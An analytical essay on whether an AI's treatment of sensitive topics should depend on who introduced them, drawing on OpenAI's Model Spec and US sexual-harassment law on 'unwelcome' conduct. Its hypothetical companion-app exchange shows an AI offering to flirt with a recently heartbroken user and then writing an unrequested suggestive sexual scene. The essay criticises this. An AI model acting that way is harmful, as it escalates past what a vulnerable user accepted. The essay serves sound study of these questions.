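# Should an AI's behaviour depend on who introduced a sensitive topic?

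## What it means to introduce a topic in a conversation with an AI

People talk with AI systems such as ChatGPT about nearly everything, including sex, self-harm, abuse, politics and death. The user may raise the topic, or the AI may raise it in a remark, a warning or an offer. Between people, it often matters who raised it. A doctor can answer a patient's question about sex in words that would be offensive as small talk, and in US harassment cases, courts consider whether the person complaining invited or wanted the conduct. People disagree about whether it should matter for an AI.

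The *initiator* is the party whose message first brings a sensitive topic, or a given level of explicitness, into the conversation. An AI following an *initiator rule* treats the same content differently depending on who introduced it, while an AI following a *content rule* considers the words and their likely effects, regardless of who introduced them. The initiator is often hard to identify, partly because of the way chats work.

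### The parts of a chat

A language model continues whatever text it receives. An application turns this into a conversation by keeping a list of messages and sending the whole list to the model each time the user writes, then adding the model's reply to the list. The application, not the model, gives each message a role that marks its source. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec distinguishes five roles (OpenAI, 2025). System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from the business that has built a product on the model, user messages from the person typing, and assistant messages from the model. Tool messages contain the output of programs the model has called, such as a web browser.

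The user and the model do not work from the same record of the conversation. Someone chatting with a companion app, a product that offers a simulated friend or partner, typically sees only their own messages and the replies, and may not know that the developer has already told the model to be affectionate. The model cannot tell whether the user is someone other than the developer. If a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the software shortens it, favouring the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know what was removed. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the model can rely only on what is observable in the current interaction, which rarely reveals the user's full situation or intent.

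Even message roles are weaker evidence of who introduced a topic than they seem, because they record how a piece of text entered the conversation, not whose idea it was. Developers can send the model any sequence of messages, including "assistant" messages that the model never wrote, and OpenAI describes the user role as partly a catch-all for data.

### What a behaviour specification is

A behaviour specification is a document in which an AI company sets out how its models should act. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which the company's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) defines as a "written set of rules, values, and behavioral expectations". It includes hard rules, which hold whatever a developer or user says, and defaults, which describe what the model should do until somebody states a preference. A user's request therefore mostly affects the defaults.

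The Spec also ranks instructions by source. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, then system messages, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Assistant messages, tool output and quoted text have no authority of their own. Under this ranking, an AI's offer to do something doesn't authorize it to go ahead, though the user's answer could.

OpenAI has since reorganised the document's guidance around five values, as it explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the post that accompanied the newest version on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI still writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work subject to both. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the old and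 new texts and finds the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged. He also contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the constitution that the rival company Anthropic has written for its model Claude, which emphasises character and virtue.

OpenAI usually aims to keep its Model Spec up to three months ahead of its models' actual behaviour, and acknowledges that the models in use do not yet fully match it. The Spec is therefore good evidence of what the company intends, but much weaker evidence of what ChatGPT will write.

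### Why sensitive topics differ

The 2025 Spec uses "sensitive content" narrowly, for material such as erotica and gore, which OpenAI allows only in some contexts. The dispute over who introduced a topic is broader and covers any topic that might hurt someone, or that a reasonable person might object to seeing without asking for it.

Sensitive topics endanger different people. With self-harm, disordered eating or delusional beliefs, the person at risk is the user, who may well have raised the topic. With a plan for violence or a letter written to torment a neighbour, the victim is outside the chat and had no part in the request. Many other remarks, such as a crude joke, a comment on someone's looks or an unprompted opinion on abortion, are objectionable only because the user did not want them.

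How much it matters that the user asked varies widely across these cases. A professor who tells the AI to mock his baldness has no grievance when it does. The tormented neighbour has the same grievance whether the user requested the letter or the AI suggested it. When a user asks for ways to starve unnoticed, the request is itself a sign of danger and, if anything, a reason for more care. A rule based on who raised the topic would go wrong somewhere if it applied uniformly to all these cases, so anyone defending such a rule has to say which topics it covers.

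Many topics also belong in more than one group. Sexual content in a story for an adult may at worst be unwanted, while the same content about a real person can harm someone outside the chat. The user's age also matters. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company's additional principles for users aged 13 to 17 have the model refuse sexualised or violent immersive roleplay.

An *escalation* is a step to a more explicit, intense or risky level of a topic already under discussion, and one party can escalate a topic that the other introduced. For example, a user who asks what happens in the body during intercourse has introduced sex as biology. An erotic reply from the AI would stay on the topic but add something the user had not introduced. This is why the definition of the initiator mentions explicitness as well as topic.

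### Five ways a topic gets in

A user most clearly introduces a topic by asking about it. What the AI then supplies is *solicited* content, though a user can accept more than they explicitly ask for. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who wants the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly accepted some swearing. It would be a stretch to say the same user had accepted a torture scene. The newest Spec also limits what the model should infer. A user can explicitly ask it to take a particular perspective, but, as Newsroom America reports, the model should not infer that wish merely from a guess about what the user would like to hear.

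In other chats the AI volunteers the topic, and the content is *unsolicited*. A sexual remark to someone who wanted a recipe is clearly bad, but volunteering a topic can also be the right thing to do. In another example in the 2025 Spec, a user who has lost a job and cannot pay the rent asks where to buy a rope. OpenAI wants the model to respond to the possibility of suicide even though the user has not mentioned it. On a literal reading of the messages, the AI introduced the topic, but most people would say that the user's message already contained it.

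Offers fall in between. The AI proposes something and the user accepts, which makes the acceptance an *elicited request*, meaning a request the user makes because the AI hinted at, offered or steered towards the content. Chat models often make such offers. In March 2026 OpenAI adjusted GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "teaser-style phrasing", such as "If you want…", according to its release notes. The change concerned tone and wasn't specific to sensitive topics. But a model that often ends its replies with an offer will sometimes offer sensitive content, and a user's "yes please" is weak evidence that the user would have thought of it alone.

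A developer can introduce a sensitive topic before the user types anything. Suppose the maker of a companion app instructs the model to play a flirtatious character. In the visible conversation the AI flirts first, but it is following an instruction that the user may never see. The messages could be identical whether the user picked the app for this character or wanted a language tutor and got one who flirts.

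A sensitive topic may also come from a document or a stored memory. Someone who uploads a coroner's report for proofreading has introduced the topic of death without asking to discuss it. Under the Spec, the model should treat instructions inside files, quotations and tool output as information unless someone with authority, such as the user, has told it to act on them.

Memory complicates the question because a topic can be present even if nobody has mentioned it in the current conversation. ChatGPT has a background process called "dreaming" that gathers context from many past conversations for use in new ones. OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec has a new section on such material. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German report on the change, quotes the principle that the model should not mention context "merely because it is available". It also describes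 OpenAI's example of a woman who once told the model that she was pregnant. A draft to her colleagues must not reveal this, since she introduced the topic in another conversation and for another audience.

### An eight-message example

These routes can all run through one short exchange. Imagine an adult using a companion app:

1. The user writes that a relationship of three years ended last week.
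2. The AI says it is sorry and asks how the user is coping.
3. The user answers that the evenings are the worst, because the flat is so quiet.
4. The AI replies that anyone this warm and funny will not stay single for long.
5. The user jokes that at this rate the next date will be with a phone.
6. The AI offers to flirt a little, just for fun, if the user would like that.
7. The user writes "sure, ha".
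8. The AI writes a suggestive scene in which the two of them spend the night together.

Who started it? The answer depends on what "it" is.

| What to look for | Message | Party |
|---|---|---|
| First mention of relationships | 1 | User |
| First mention of romance between the two | 5, or 4 if the compliment counts | User or AI |
| First offer | 6 | AI |
| First mention of sex | 8 | AI |
| First clear escalation | 8 | AI |

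An initiator rule can't be applied to message 8 until someone chooses a row, and with it a topic. If the topic is relationships, the user introduced it and the AI only followed, but if the topic is sex, the AI introduced it, since none of the user's four messages had gone that far. A defender of the AI's conduct might answer that flirting tends to progress, and that a person who accepts it from a companion app has some idea where it leads. That is a fair point about some users, but this user accepted in two words, a week after a breakup, which is weak evidence that they expected the conversation to turn to sex.

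Messages 5 and 7 make the example hard. Both are *apparent invitations*, meaning words that look like a request or an opening but may be a joke, politeness, pressure or a contrivance. Message 7 is also an elicited request, because it answers an offer. Even at face value, it accepts only flirting, so the level of explicitness the AI chose for the scene in message 8 was unsolicited.

Under a content rule, the table is irrelevant. The AI would consider what the scene contains and how it is likely to affect this user, and would reach the same result if the user had asked for the scene outright in message 1. The breakup still matters because someone lonely and recently hurt may respond differently from someone passing the time, but it has no bearing on who gave permission.

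The model may also have received more than these eight messages. If the developer instructed the character to steer every chat towards romance, then the offer in message 6 began with the developer, and the user has no way of knowing that. The exchange can also affect later chats. Suppose the app stores a note, based only on "sure, ha", that this user enjoys flirting, and next month the AI opens with a flirtatious line. Judging by KIberblick's account, the October 2026 Spec discourages such a note because the model should not turn a one-off request into a standing preference unless the user says so, and should keep what the user said separate from what it has inferred.

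There are three main positions on a case like this. The first is that an AI may go further with a topic the user raised than with one it raised itself. The second is that only content and effects should count, so whether message 8 is acceptable doesn't depend on who led up to it. The third is that the user's opening is only evidence of what the user wants, which the AI should weigh with everything else it can observe.

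## Harassment law's test of whether conduct was welcome

For more than forty years, US judges have had to decide whether the person complaining had invited an office joke, a touch or a proposition. Their decisions contain a partly worked-out initiator rule for people, although who started it is only one of the factors they consider.

### The elements of a claim

The cases arise under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin but does not mention sexual harassment. In 1980 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, issued guidelines treating harassment as a form of sex discrimination, and in 1986 the Supreme Court agreed. The guidelines, which appear in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Sexual harassment* (2009), cover only "unwelcome" advances,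 requests for sexual favours and other sexual conduct.

Lawyers distinguish two kinds of claim. In a *quid pro quo* claim, a boss has made a job or some benefit depend on sex. In a *hostile work environment* claim, sexual conduct has made the workplace abusive, even if the employee never lost pay or a promotion. *Unwelcomeness Reconsidered*, a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, sets out what most lower courts require a plaintiff to prove about the conduct:

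1. It was unwelcome.
2. It was based on her sex.
3. It was severe or pervasive enough to alter the conditions of her employment, both in her own eyes and in those of a reasonable person.
4. The employer is responsible for it, for instance because a supervisor did it, or because managers knew about it and failed to act.

Writers in this field conventionally call the plaintiff "she", but men can sue too, and they filed about 18 per cent of the sexual harassment charges that the EEOC received in 2012. The defendant is the employer. Nearly every federal court of appeals has held that an employee can't use Title VII to sue the colleague who harassed her.

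The "severe or pervasive" element works much like a content rule, because the court considers how bad the conduct was and how it would affect a reasonable person. Who initiated the conduct matters when the court decides whether it was unwelcome. A plaintiff must prove both elements, so a remark may be lawful either because it was trivial or because she invited it. Severity is usually harder to prove, so the welcomeness test decides fewer cases than its place at the top of the list suggests.

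### Two questions in one definition

The standard definition of unwelcome conduct comes from *Henson v. City of Dundee*, a 1982 decision of the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. The plaintiff's supervisor had subjected her to demeaning sexual questions and repeatedly asked her for sex. The EEOC's *Policy Guidance on Current Issues of Sexual Harassment* (1990) quotes the court's test, under which conduct is unwelcome if the employee "did not solicit or incite it" and "regarded the conduct as undesirable or offensive".

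The court thereby joined two questions, who started it and how the employee received it. They can have different answers, and under the *Henson* wording a plaintiff needs the right answer to both:

| | She wanted it | She found it undesirable or offensive |
|---|---|---|
| She solicited or incited it | Not unwelcome | Not unwelcome |
| She did neither | Not unwelcome | Unwelcome |

Under *Henson*, who started the conduct matters only if the employee disliked it. In that case, her claim can fail if she provoked it.

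The outcome depends heavily on how broadly a court reads "incite", since people can provoke a remark without asking for it. In *Gan v. Kepro Circuit Systems*, another case from 1982, the plaintiff regularly used vulgar language, asked male colleagues about their marital sex lives and described her own sexual encounters. The court found that any propositions or sexual remarks from co-workers were "prompted by her own sexual aggressiveness" and rejected her claim. It treated even propositions as a natural consequence of her introducing the topic, but someone can enjoy talking about sex at work without wanting to have sex with anyone there.

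Other courts have read the invitation more narrowly. In *Swentek v. US Air* (1987), the trial court had reasoned that a woman who used foul language was not the kind of person such comments could offend. The appeals court disagreed and asked whether she had welcomed the particular conduct from the particular man, whom she had told to leave her alone. StopVAW (2019), a website on violence against women, describes a 2011 case from a Walmart in Puerto Rico where employees customarily greeted each other with a kiss on the cheek. The court held that the plaintiff's acceptance of the greeting was not evidence of whether he was receptive when the harasser "forcefully sucked on his neck". Under this approach, a welcome covers only a particular person and level of intimacy, so more intimate conduct must be welcomed separately.

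### Going along with something unwanted

In a 1977 case, Judge MacKinnon observed that it may be hard to tell apart advances that are "invited, uninvited-but-welcome, offensive-but-tolerated, and flatly rejected". The Supreme Court considered the tolerated kind in *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* (1986). Mechelle Vinson alleged that her supervisor at the bank had fondled her in front of other employees, followed her into the women's restroom, repeatedly forced her to have sex and raped her several times. She said she had "agreed" to intercourse forty to fifty times, and testified that she submitted because she feared for her job. The supervisor and the bank denied all of it.

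The trial court never decided who was telling the truth. It reasoned that if there had been a sexual relationship, it was voluntary and had nothing to do with Vinson's continued employment. The Supreme Court held that the trial court should have asked whether Vinson "by her conduct indicated that the alleged sexual advances were unwelcome", not whether she took part voluntarily. Even without physical force, she might have taken part in sex she didn't want because she could have lost her job by refusing. The Court called unwelcomeness the "gravamen", or gist, of any sexual harassment claim.

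This goes beyond both halves of *Henson*, because an employee may have done nothing to invite the conduct and disliked it throughout, yet shown no sign of her dislike. *Unwelcomeness Reconsidered* points out a tension between the Court's two instructions, since taking part does not defeat a claim but the plaintiff apparently has to have signalled her objection. Vinson alleged that she submitted because she feared losing her job, and that fear would also have given her a reason to hide her dislike. The Court also allowed evidence about a complainant's dress and sexual fantasies, though a later rule of evidence has narrowed that ruling.

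The Court also did not settle whose point of view decides whether conduct was welcome. *The Unwelcome Requirement in Sexual Harassment*, a 2014 note in the *William & Mary Law Review*, distinguishes four options: what the plaintiff felt, what a reasonable person in her position would have felt, what the accused knew, and what a reasonable person in his position would have known. In the note's example, an employee named Sarah makes sexually explicit jokes with her co-workers but never with her supervisor, Andrew. He starts aiming such jokes at her and continues for months. She never laughs, replies or complains, though she sometimes smiles. Sarah may well win if her feelings decide the case, but if Andrew's actual beliefs decide it, she could lose because of her smiles and her reputation. A court that asks what a reasonable supervisor would have known has to judge how strongly a subordinate's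 smile suggests that she welcomes the jokes.

### Withdrawing a welcome

Under the 1990 guidance, EEOC investigators were to look at the whole record and give particular weight to any complaint made during the harassment or shortly afterwards. A complaint was helpful but not essential, because victims may fear repercussions. A woman's consistent failure to respond to suggestive comments could sometimes be enough to communicate that they were unwelcome.

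The EEOC also said that an employee's own off-colour jokes might suggest that she did not mind similar ones, but would not excuse comments that were more extreme, abusive or persistent. They also would not excuse a physical assault or a supervisor who made her job depend on sex.

The guidance was stricter with someone who had willingly joined in and then stopped. She "must clearly notify the alleged harasser that his conduct is no longer welcome". If he continued and she did not report it to higher management or the EEOC, her failure to do so was evidence, though not conclusive, that she still welcomed the conduct. In an earlier decision, the EEOC found no harassment of an employee who had told bawdy jokes and used vulgar language during her first two months in a job and then stopped. Stopping was not enough to show her colleagues that anything had changed.

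Silence could therefore amount to a refusal from someone who had never joined in, but if the person had joined in before, it left their earlier welcome in force. This helps colleagues who need to know what is welcome, but it makes it hard for someone who has joked along for a few weeks to withdraw that welcome.

### Did *Harris* absorb the test?

In *Harris v. Forklift Systems* (1993), the Supreme Court held that a hostile environment must be hostile both objectively, to a reasonable person, and subjectively, to the victim. The Court did not use the word "unwelcome". Some courts and the EEOC have since argued that the older requirement that conduct be unwelcome is redundant, because nobody welcomes conduct that they experience as hostile.

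The argument for folding unwelcomeness into hostility works for the half of *Henson* that concerns how the employee received the conduct, but not for the requirement that she did not "solicit or incite" it. An employee can start an exchange of insults and come to find the replies abusive. She then meets the subjective part of *Harris* but may still fail *Henson*. If unwelcomeness were folded into hostility, who started the exchange could still be evidence of how she felt, or of how a reasonable person would have taken the replies, but it would no longer decide the case by itself.

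The EEOC adopted the argument in a draft of September 2023. *Unwelcomeness Reconsidered* says that the draft deleted the unwelcomeness requirement entirely, while the law firm Jackson Lewis said that the EEOC kept it but treated it as "effectively subsumed" by *Harris*. The practical difference is small, since on either account proof of hostility would also prove unwelcomeness.

The EEOC published the final text, *Enforcement Guidance on Harassment in the Workplace*, in April 2024. The agency conceded that the Supreme Court had not explicitly dropped unwelcomeness and that some courts still treated it as a separate element, but called doing so "an unnecessary step". Under the guidance, a complainant's own statement that she found the conduct hostile would generally be enough to prove that she did. Tolerating the conduct or joining in did not necessarily count against her, and accepting one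 form of sexual conduct did not mean accepting a more severe form.

The strict duty to give notice also disappeared. The EEOC now said that a person's perception can change, for example after a romantic relationship ends. Notice still mattered to whether the conduct was objectively hostile. Asking a colleague on a date may be harmless, but asking again after a clear refusal is easier to call hostile.

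The 2024 guidance passed by three votes to two, and in May 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down parts of it because of how it defined "sex", according to FordHarrison's *EEOC Rescinds 2024 Enforcement Guidance on Harassment in the Workplace, What's Next?*. On 22 January 2026, less than two years after adopting the guidance, the commission voted two to one to repeal all of it. The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, objected that the passages on sexual orientation and gender identity went beyond Supreme Court precedent and that the agency had no power to issue substantive rules, according to CWC's *EEOC Rescinds Guidance On Workplace Harassment* (2026). Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal, who dissented, would have cut only the disputed sections. Michigan Public (2026) quotes her complaint that the majority was acting "without public input". The reported dispute did not concern whether conduct was welcome.

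The repeal did not change what plaintiffs must prove, because EEOC guidance never bound the courts. The EEOC (2026) quoted Lucas as saying that the discrimination laws and the Supreme Court's interpretations of them "remain firmly in place". *Meritor* is one of those interpretations, and most lower courts still list unwelcomeness as an element. Some consider it together with subjective hostility, and others state it without analysing it when the employer does not dispute it. When the employer does dispute it, the plaintiff's burden can be light. In 2018 the appeals court for the Fourth Circuit called the element "not a high hurdle" and said an employee could meet it by telling the harasser or her employer that she objected to the conduct. But courts elsewhere have dismissed claims because the plaintiff's refusals were too polite.

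### The case for the test

There are good reasons for the test, although legal commentators have criticised it since its beginnings. Colleagues do flirt, date and sleep together, and in its brief in *Meritor*, the US government warned that without the requirement, one party to a consensual relationship could use a lawsuit to punish the other. It added that in a sexual advance, the same words may be a threat or a compliment depending on the context. According to *The Unwelcome Requirement in Sexual Harassment*, even the legal scholar Susan Estrich, who strongly opposed the requirement, recognised that its strongest justification is keeping consensual sex at work from becoming grounds for a lawsuit.

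A second argument concerns fair warning. *Sexual Harassment*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market advocacy group, argues that the test originally had an objective side, so people could tell when their words had become a problem and a plaintiff could not sue over remarks like those she had made herself. It cites a federal appeals judge, Edith Jones, as saying that suits by plaintiffs who made similar remarks are common. If unwelcomeness means only that the plaintiff was privately offended, a speaker may have no way of knowing that a joke has crossed the line. CEI fears that employers will respond by suppressing far more speech than they need to, and quotes a Maryland civil rights agency's advice to avoid potentially offensive remarks.

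CEI also draws the opposite conclusion from the *Harris* argument. If a purely subjective reading makes unwelcomeness redundant, that may be a reason to restore the test's objective meaning rather than drop the test. This is a fair reply, because the "solicit or incite" half of *Henson* was never redundant.

The defence is strongest for mild or ambiguous conduct between equals. Two colleagues who have swapped rude jokes for a year have each given the other reason to think the jokes are fine, and asking either of them to object before suing is not much of a burden. The defence is much weaker when a supervisor is involved, since the person who has to object may be risking her job. The need for fair warning also doesn't show that the plaintiff should have to prove the conduct was unwelcome. *The Unwelcome Requirement in Sexual Harassment* notes that relatives suing over a wrongful death do not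 have to prove that the death was unwelcome. A court could instead leave it to the employer to argue and prove that the plaintiff invited the conduct.

### What carries over to an AI

Several distinctions courts have drawn apply to a chat almost unchanged. In the companion-app example, a judge who reasoned as in *Gan* might say that the user's joke about dating a phone had set the tone. On the reasoning of *Swentek* and the Puerto Rico case, "sure, ha" accepted only flirting, so the suggestive scene would have to be welcome in its own right. Under *Meritor*, a person can go along with something without wanting it. AI designers would be sensible to keep these distinctions whether or not they adopt an initiator rule.

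The reasons for giving the accused the benefit of the doubt apply less well to an AI. When a court protects a consensual relationship, it protects two people who may both value it. An AI has no romantic interest of its own to protect, and no career that a mistaken accusation could end. That leaves the user's interest, which is the part of the defenders' case that matters most for AI. Adults who enjoy bawdy jokes or a flirtatious character lose something if the AI treats every invitation with suspicion.

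Fair warning also matters less for an AI. An employee who misreads a colleague may have had no comfortable way to find out, but an AI can ask before it escalates, even if the question is slightly awkward. It has little need for the 1990 rule that a past welcome stands until the other person clearly withdraws it. If someone who flirted with a companion app last month now writes only about work, the AI can stop flirting without waiting for an objection.

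Vinson said she submitted because she feared for her job. Users can usually close an app without risking their livelihood, so their "yes" is less likely to conceal that kind of pressure. But some users grow attached to an AI companion, some employees have to use the AI their employer has chosen, and leaving does not undo having read something upsetting.

Courts also decide about one workplace after the event, once they have heard witnesses and judged who is believable. An AI company sets its policy beforehand, for many conversations it has not seen. If the policy counts a nervous joke as an invitation, the model may repeat the mistake with every user who makes one. But the company can choose a stricter standard than the law sets for employers. Title VII determines when an employer must pay damages, and few people would find a chatbot's unwanted sexual remarks acceptable just because they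 fell short of the legal threshold of "severe or pervasive".

The company also holds most of the power. It and the developer decide, largely out of the user's sight, what character the AI plays, whether the AI makes offers and what it remembers. The company is more like the employer in a Title VII case than a misunderstood colleague. If the user had to prove that a remark was unwelcome, the burden would fall on the party who knows least about why the AI made it.

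Courts developed the test for conduct that is wrong largely because the other person does not want it. The test fails when the content itself is dangerous. If a user in despair asks for a method of suicide, the answers to both of *Henson*'s questions favour giving it.

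## Proof problems and criticisms of the welcomeness test

Judges usually have to decide what a joke, a smile or a long stretch without objection meant, because they rarely have evidence of a plain invitation. In *Meritor*, the Supreme Court warned that the question of whether conduct was unwelcome "presents difficult problems of proof" and depends largely on which witnesses are believable.

In many cases, though, the judge decides before hearing any witnesses. An employer can ask for summary judgment, which ends the case if no reasonable jury could find for the plaintiff, so one judge's reading of an email can decide the outcome. According to figures in *Unwelcomeness Reconsidered*, about half of sexual harassment cases settle, judges dismiss another 35 to 40 per cent before trial, and only about 3 to 6 per cent reach trial.

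### Reading an invitation from conduct

The most notorious example is *Reed v. Shepard* (1991), brought by a civilian jailer in a county sheriff's department. According to Salmon's *Whoever Fights Monsters*, she alleged that colleagues had handcuffed her to a toilet and pushed her face into the water, punched her in the kidneys, sprayed her with mace and put an electric cattle prod between her legs. She had cursed, told sexual jokes, given a male colleague a suggestive gag gift and sometimes worn no bra under her T-shirt.

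Reed testified that she hoped to join the police and needed her colleagues to accept her, so she tolerated the treatment and kept quiet. Her supervisors took part too, and she said that an officer who informed on another could get hurt. The appeals court called the men's behaviour repulsive by any objective standard but upheld the ruling for the employer, because the trial evidence strongly supported the finding that she had welcomed it.

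Reed's jokes were evidence that she didn't mind jokes, but they had no bearing on whether she minded the cattle prod. In *Powers v. Chase Bankcard Services* (2012), a trial judge drew the distinction that the *Reed* court had missed. An employee who had once flicked a rubber band at a colleague could still take offence when he constantly flicked rubber bands at her breasts and buttocks.

Ron Ryan, a sandblaster with an IQ of 56 and a stutter, sued under disability law, where the elements of a hostile environment claim are much the same. His foreman frequently called him stupid, an idiot and worse. Ryan called the foreman "fatty" and "Shrek", and the two men regularly pinched and hit each other. In *Ron Ryan v. Capital Contractors, Inc* (2012), the Eighth Circuit assumed that the foreman's conduct offended Ryan and that Ryan had repeatedly asked the foreman to stop, but still found that he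 had "failed to send a consistent signal". *Unwelcomeness Reconsidered* presents this as the reason he lost, but the judges wrote only that it was "not clear" that the conduct was unwelcome, then held that it was not severe enough and that management had no reason to know of it.

The same opinion compares conduct more carefully when it considers a fight between Ryan and the foreman. The company had fired Ryan for hitting the foreman, who had grabbed him first, but had only demoted and suspended the foreman. The judges accepted the difference in punishment because grabbing and hitting were "objectively different conduct", whoever started the fight. They didn't apply this reasoning to the name-calling, although a man who calls someone "Fatty" has hardly invited a taunt about his intellectual disability.

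Plaintiffs have also lost because they refused too gently. In *Mangrum v. Republic Industries* (2003), a used-car saleswoman had joined in some of the crude banter at work and alleged that a colleague sexually assaulted her, verbally and physically. She had sometimes told him no, but added things like "I'm busy" or "not now". The judge thought these additions tended to "negate the effect" of the no, and granted summary judgment. But people often say they are busy when they mean never, and a man who keeps hearing it should take it as a refusal, even though "not now" literally leaves room for a later yes.

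Pamela Mahler, a regional president at a title company, received an off-colour joke by email from the chief executive and replied, "No offense taken." She later sued, and lost on appeal. According to Justia's summary, *Mahler v. First Dakota Title Limited Partnership* (2019), the court held that her actions showed she had not personally experienced offensive or unwelcome harassment. According to Midpage's summary, *Pamela Mahler v. First Dakota* (2019), the court also considered a single incident too mild, so she would probably have lost anyway. It is usually sensible to take people at their word, but an employee who minded the joke might well have sent her chief executive the same reply.

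Other judges have left such questions to a jury. In *Clegg v. Falcon Plastics* (2006), the plaintiff had emailed her supervisor asking him to "talk dirty to her", and said she was joking. This was far more explicit than anything Mahler wrote, but the appeals court reversed summary judgment because the email did not prove "as a matter of law" that she had invited what allegedly followed. A jury could decide that she was joking, or that she had wanted dirty talk and nothing more. In *Blades v. J & S Professional Pharmacy* (2020), the plaintiff had voiced no objection, but the judge sent the case to a jury because the accused should have inferred her discomfort from her body language. *Unwelcomeness Reconsidered* calls such decisions a minority, although the article it cites for this dates from 2000.

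Some plaintiffs who joined in probably did welcome the conduct. The law firm BrownWinick (2020) describes a plaintiff named Gibson who accused at least 14 colleagues of crude comments and touching. She had received several complaints and warnings over the years about her own language and behaviour. She had told a company investigator that she "loved it there", was rarely offended and had handled it when she was. This is much better evidence of welcomeness than a polite email, since she was describing how she felt about the whole workplace and went well beyond what politeness required.

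### Speech, dress and Rule 412

The Supreme Court also wrote in *Meritor* that a complainant's "sexually provocative speech or dress" was "obviously relevant" to whether she welcomed an advance. Lawyers can get such evidence admitted fairly easily under the ordinary rules. It only has to make some important fact slightly more or less probable. A judge may exclude it under Federal Rule of Evidence 403 only if the danger of unfair prejudice and similar harms substantially outweighs its value as proof, so the jury hears it in a close case.

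Rule 412, the "rape shield" rule, had restricted evidence about a victim's other sexual behaviour since 1978, but only in criminal trials. Oshige (1995) noted in *What's Sex Got to Do with It?* that the rule protected a woman who brought rape charges against her supervisor from questions about her sexual history. But if she sued over the same conduct in civil court, she could expect questions about her past boyfriends, her clothes and her sense of humour.

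In 1994 Congress extended Rule 412 to civil cases, including harassment suits, despite the Supreme Court's concern that this would encroach on defendants' rights. As Salmon explains, the amended rule reverses the balance in Rule 403, so in a close case the jury doesn't hear the evidence. A judge may admit evidence of an alleged victim's sexual behaviour or predisposition only if its value as proof *substantially outweighs* the potential harm to a victim and the risk of turning the jury unfairly against either side. "Behaviour" includes fantasies and dreams. Evidence of reputation is admissible only if the alleged victim has made it an issue herself.

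The change solved only part of the problem, since the drafters concede in their notes that some evidence of sexual behaviour in the workplace may still be relevant. Salmon suggests that *Reed* might have been decided differently under the amended rule. The employer would probably have had more trouble introducing the evidence about Reed's bra. But Reed told her jokes and gave her gag gift at work, among the people she accused, and a judge could still let a jury hear about such conduct.

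*Graf v. Morristown-Hamblen Hospital Association*, a 2025 Sixth Circuit decision, shows how much evidence about a plaintiff's sexual behaviour courts can still admit. A nursing technician reported that a hospital security guard had raped her, and the hospital fired her for having sex on its property. When she sued for retaliation, the trial judge let the jury see explicit photographs and messages about her sexual preferences that she had sent to the guard. The jury found for the hospital. The appeals court upheld the verdict, reasoning that the evidence concerned her consent to this particular encounter and not her reputation. Messages to the accused are better evidence of an invitation than an outfit that everyone in the building could see, but they don't establish what she agreed to on the day.

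### How people respond to unwanted advances

A judge who expects a clear refusal is predicting how people behave, and psychologists have tested that prediction. Julie Woodzicka and Marianne LaFrance (2001) compared women who imagined a job interviewer asking them sexually harassing questions with women who faced such questions in an experimental interview. *Unwelcomeness Reconsidered* reports that the women who imagined the interview expected to feel angry, but those who went through it reported being afraid. Someone who expects to be angry will probably also expect to object, so judges and jurors who ask themselves what they would have done may overestimate how readily they would have refused.

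People who make advances can also misjudge the situation. The psychologists Vanessa Bohns and Lauren DeVincent state their conclusion in the title of a 2018 paper, *Rejecting Unwanted Romantic Advances Is More Difficult Than Suitors Realize*. A suitor may therefore honestly believe that an unwilling colleague would have said no.

Power seems to make the misreading worse. *The Unwelcome Requirement in Sexual Harassment* describes a series of experiments that Jonathan Kunstman and Jon Maner published in 2011. The first involved 66 psychology students. The researchers told some students that they had done well on a leadership test and would control a joint task and its reward, and told the rest that everyone would work as equals. The students then completed word fragments such as "S_X", and those with power produced more sexual words.

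In the second experiment, with 55 students, those with power were more likely, after watching a short video of their partner, to expect the partner to be sexually interested in them, but no more likely to expect the partner to like them. In a later face-to-face version, participants with power overestimated the partner's interest even after the researchers accounted for the interest the partner had shown. The students had only a few minutes of pretend authority, so the size of the effect may not carry over to managers in offices. But the results are a reason to be wary of a boss's interpretation of a subordinate's friendliness.

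James Gruber and Michael Smith (1995) interviewed women about harassment they had experienced at work. They found that 34.1 per cent were willing to respond directly to a supervisor, compared with 39.8 per cent for a client or customer and 49.1 per cent for a co-worker. Of the women harassed by a supervisor, 12.5 per cent quit afterwards, compared with 1.2 per cent of those harassed by a co-worker.

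These figures allow a rough estimate of how strongly silence indicates that conduct was welcome. Suppose that nobody who welcomes a supervisor's conduct tells him to stop, and that about 66 per cent of those who don't welcome it say nothing to him. Silence is then about 1.5 times as likely if the conduct is welcome as if it isn't (1 ÷ 0.66). An observer who initially put the chance that an employee welcomed the conduct at 20 per cent should still put it below 30 per cent after learning that she kept quiet. For a co-worker's conduct the ratio is about 2, so silence is stronger evidence but still weak.

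Not all the research agrees. Studies from 1982 and 1997 found that victims were more likely to report a harasser who had authority over them. But the 1997 study also found that they were less likely to confront him, so the two sets of results may be consistent. An employee may find it safer to complain to someone else than to confront her boss directly.

An AI that took a user's failure to object as a sign of welcome would be relying on similar evidence. The user has less reason to be afraid, but many people ignore a remark they dislike and carry on.

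### The main objections, and how good the replies are

Critics have long complained that the test puts the person harassed on trial instead of the harasser. Juliano (1992), in *Did She Ask for It?*, compared this with the 1991 Senate hearings on Clarence Thomas's nomination to the Supreme Court, where senators asked Anita Hill how she could have tolerated his alleged conduct without complaining. The prospect of such questions may deter people with good claims from suing. Salmon replies that an employer has a legitimate interest in showing that the plaintiff consented, and needs evidence to do so. This is a good reason to let a court examine what passed between her and the accused, but not her clothes, which are not an invitation to anyone in particular, or the jokes she told to other people.

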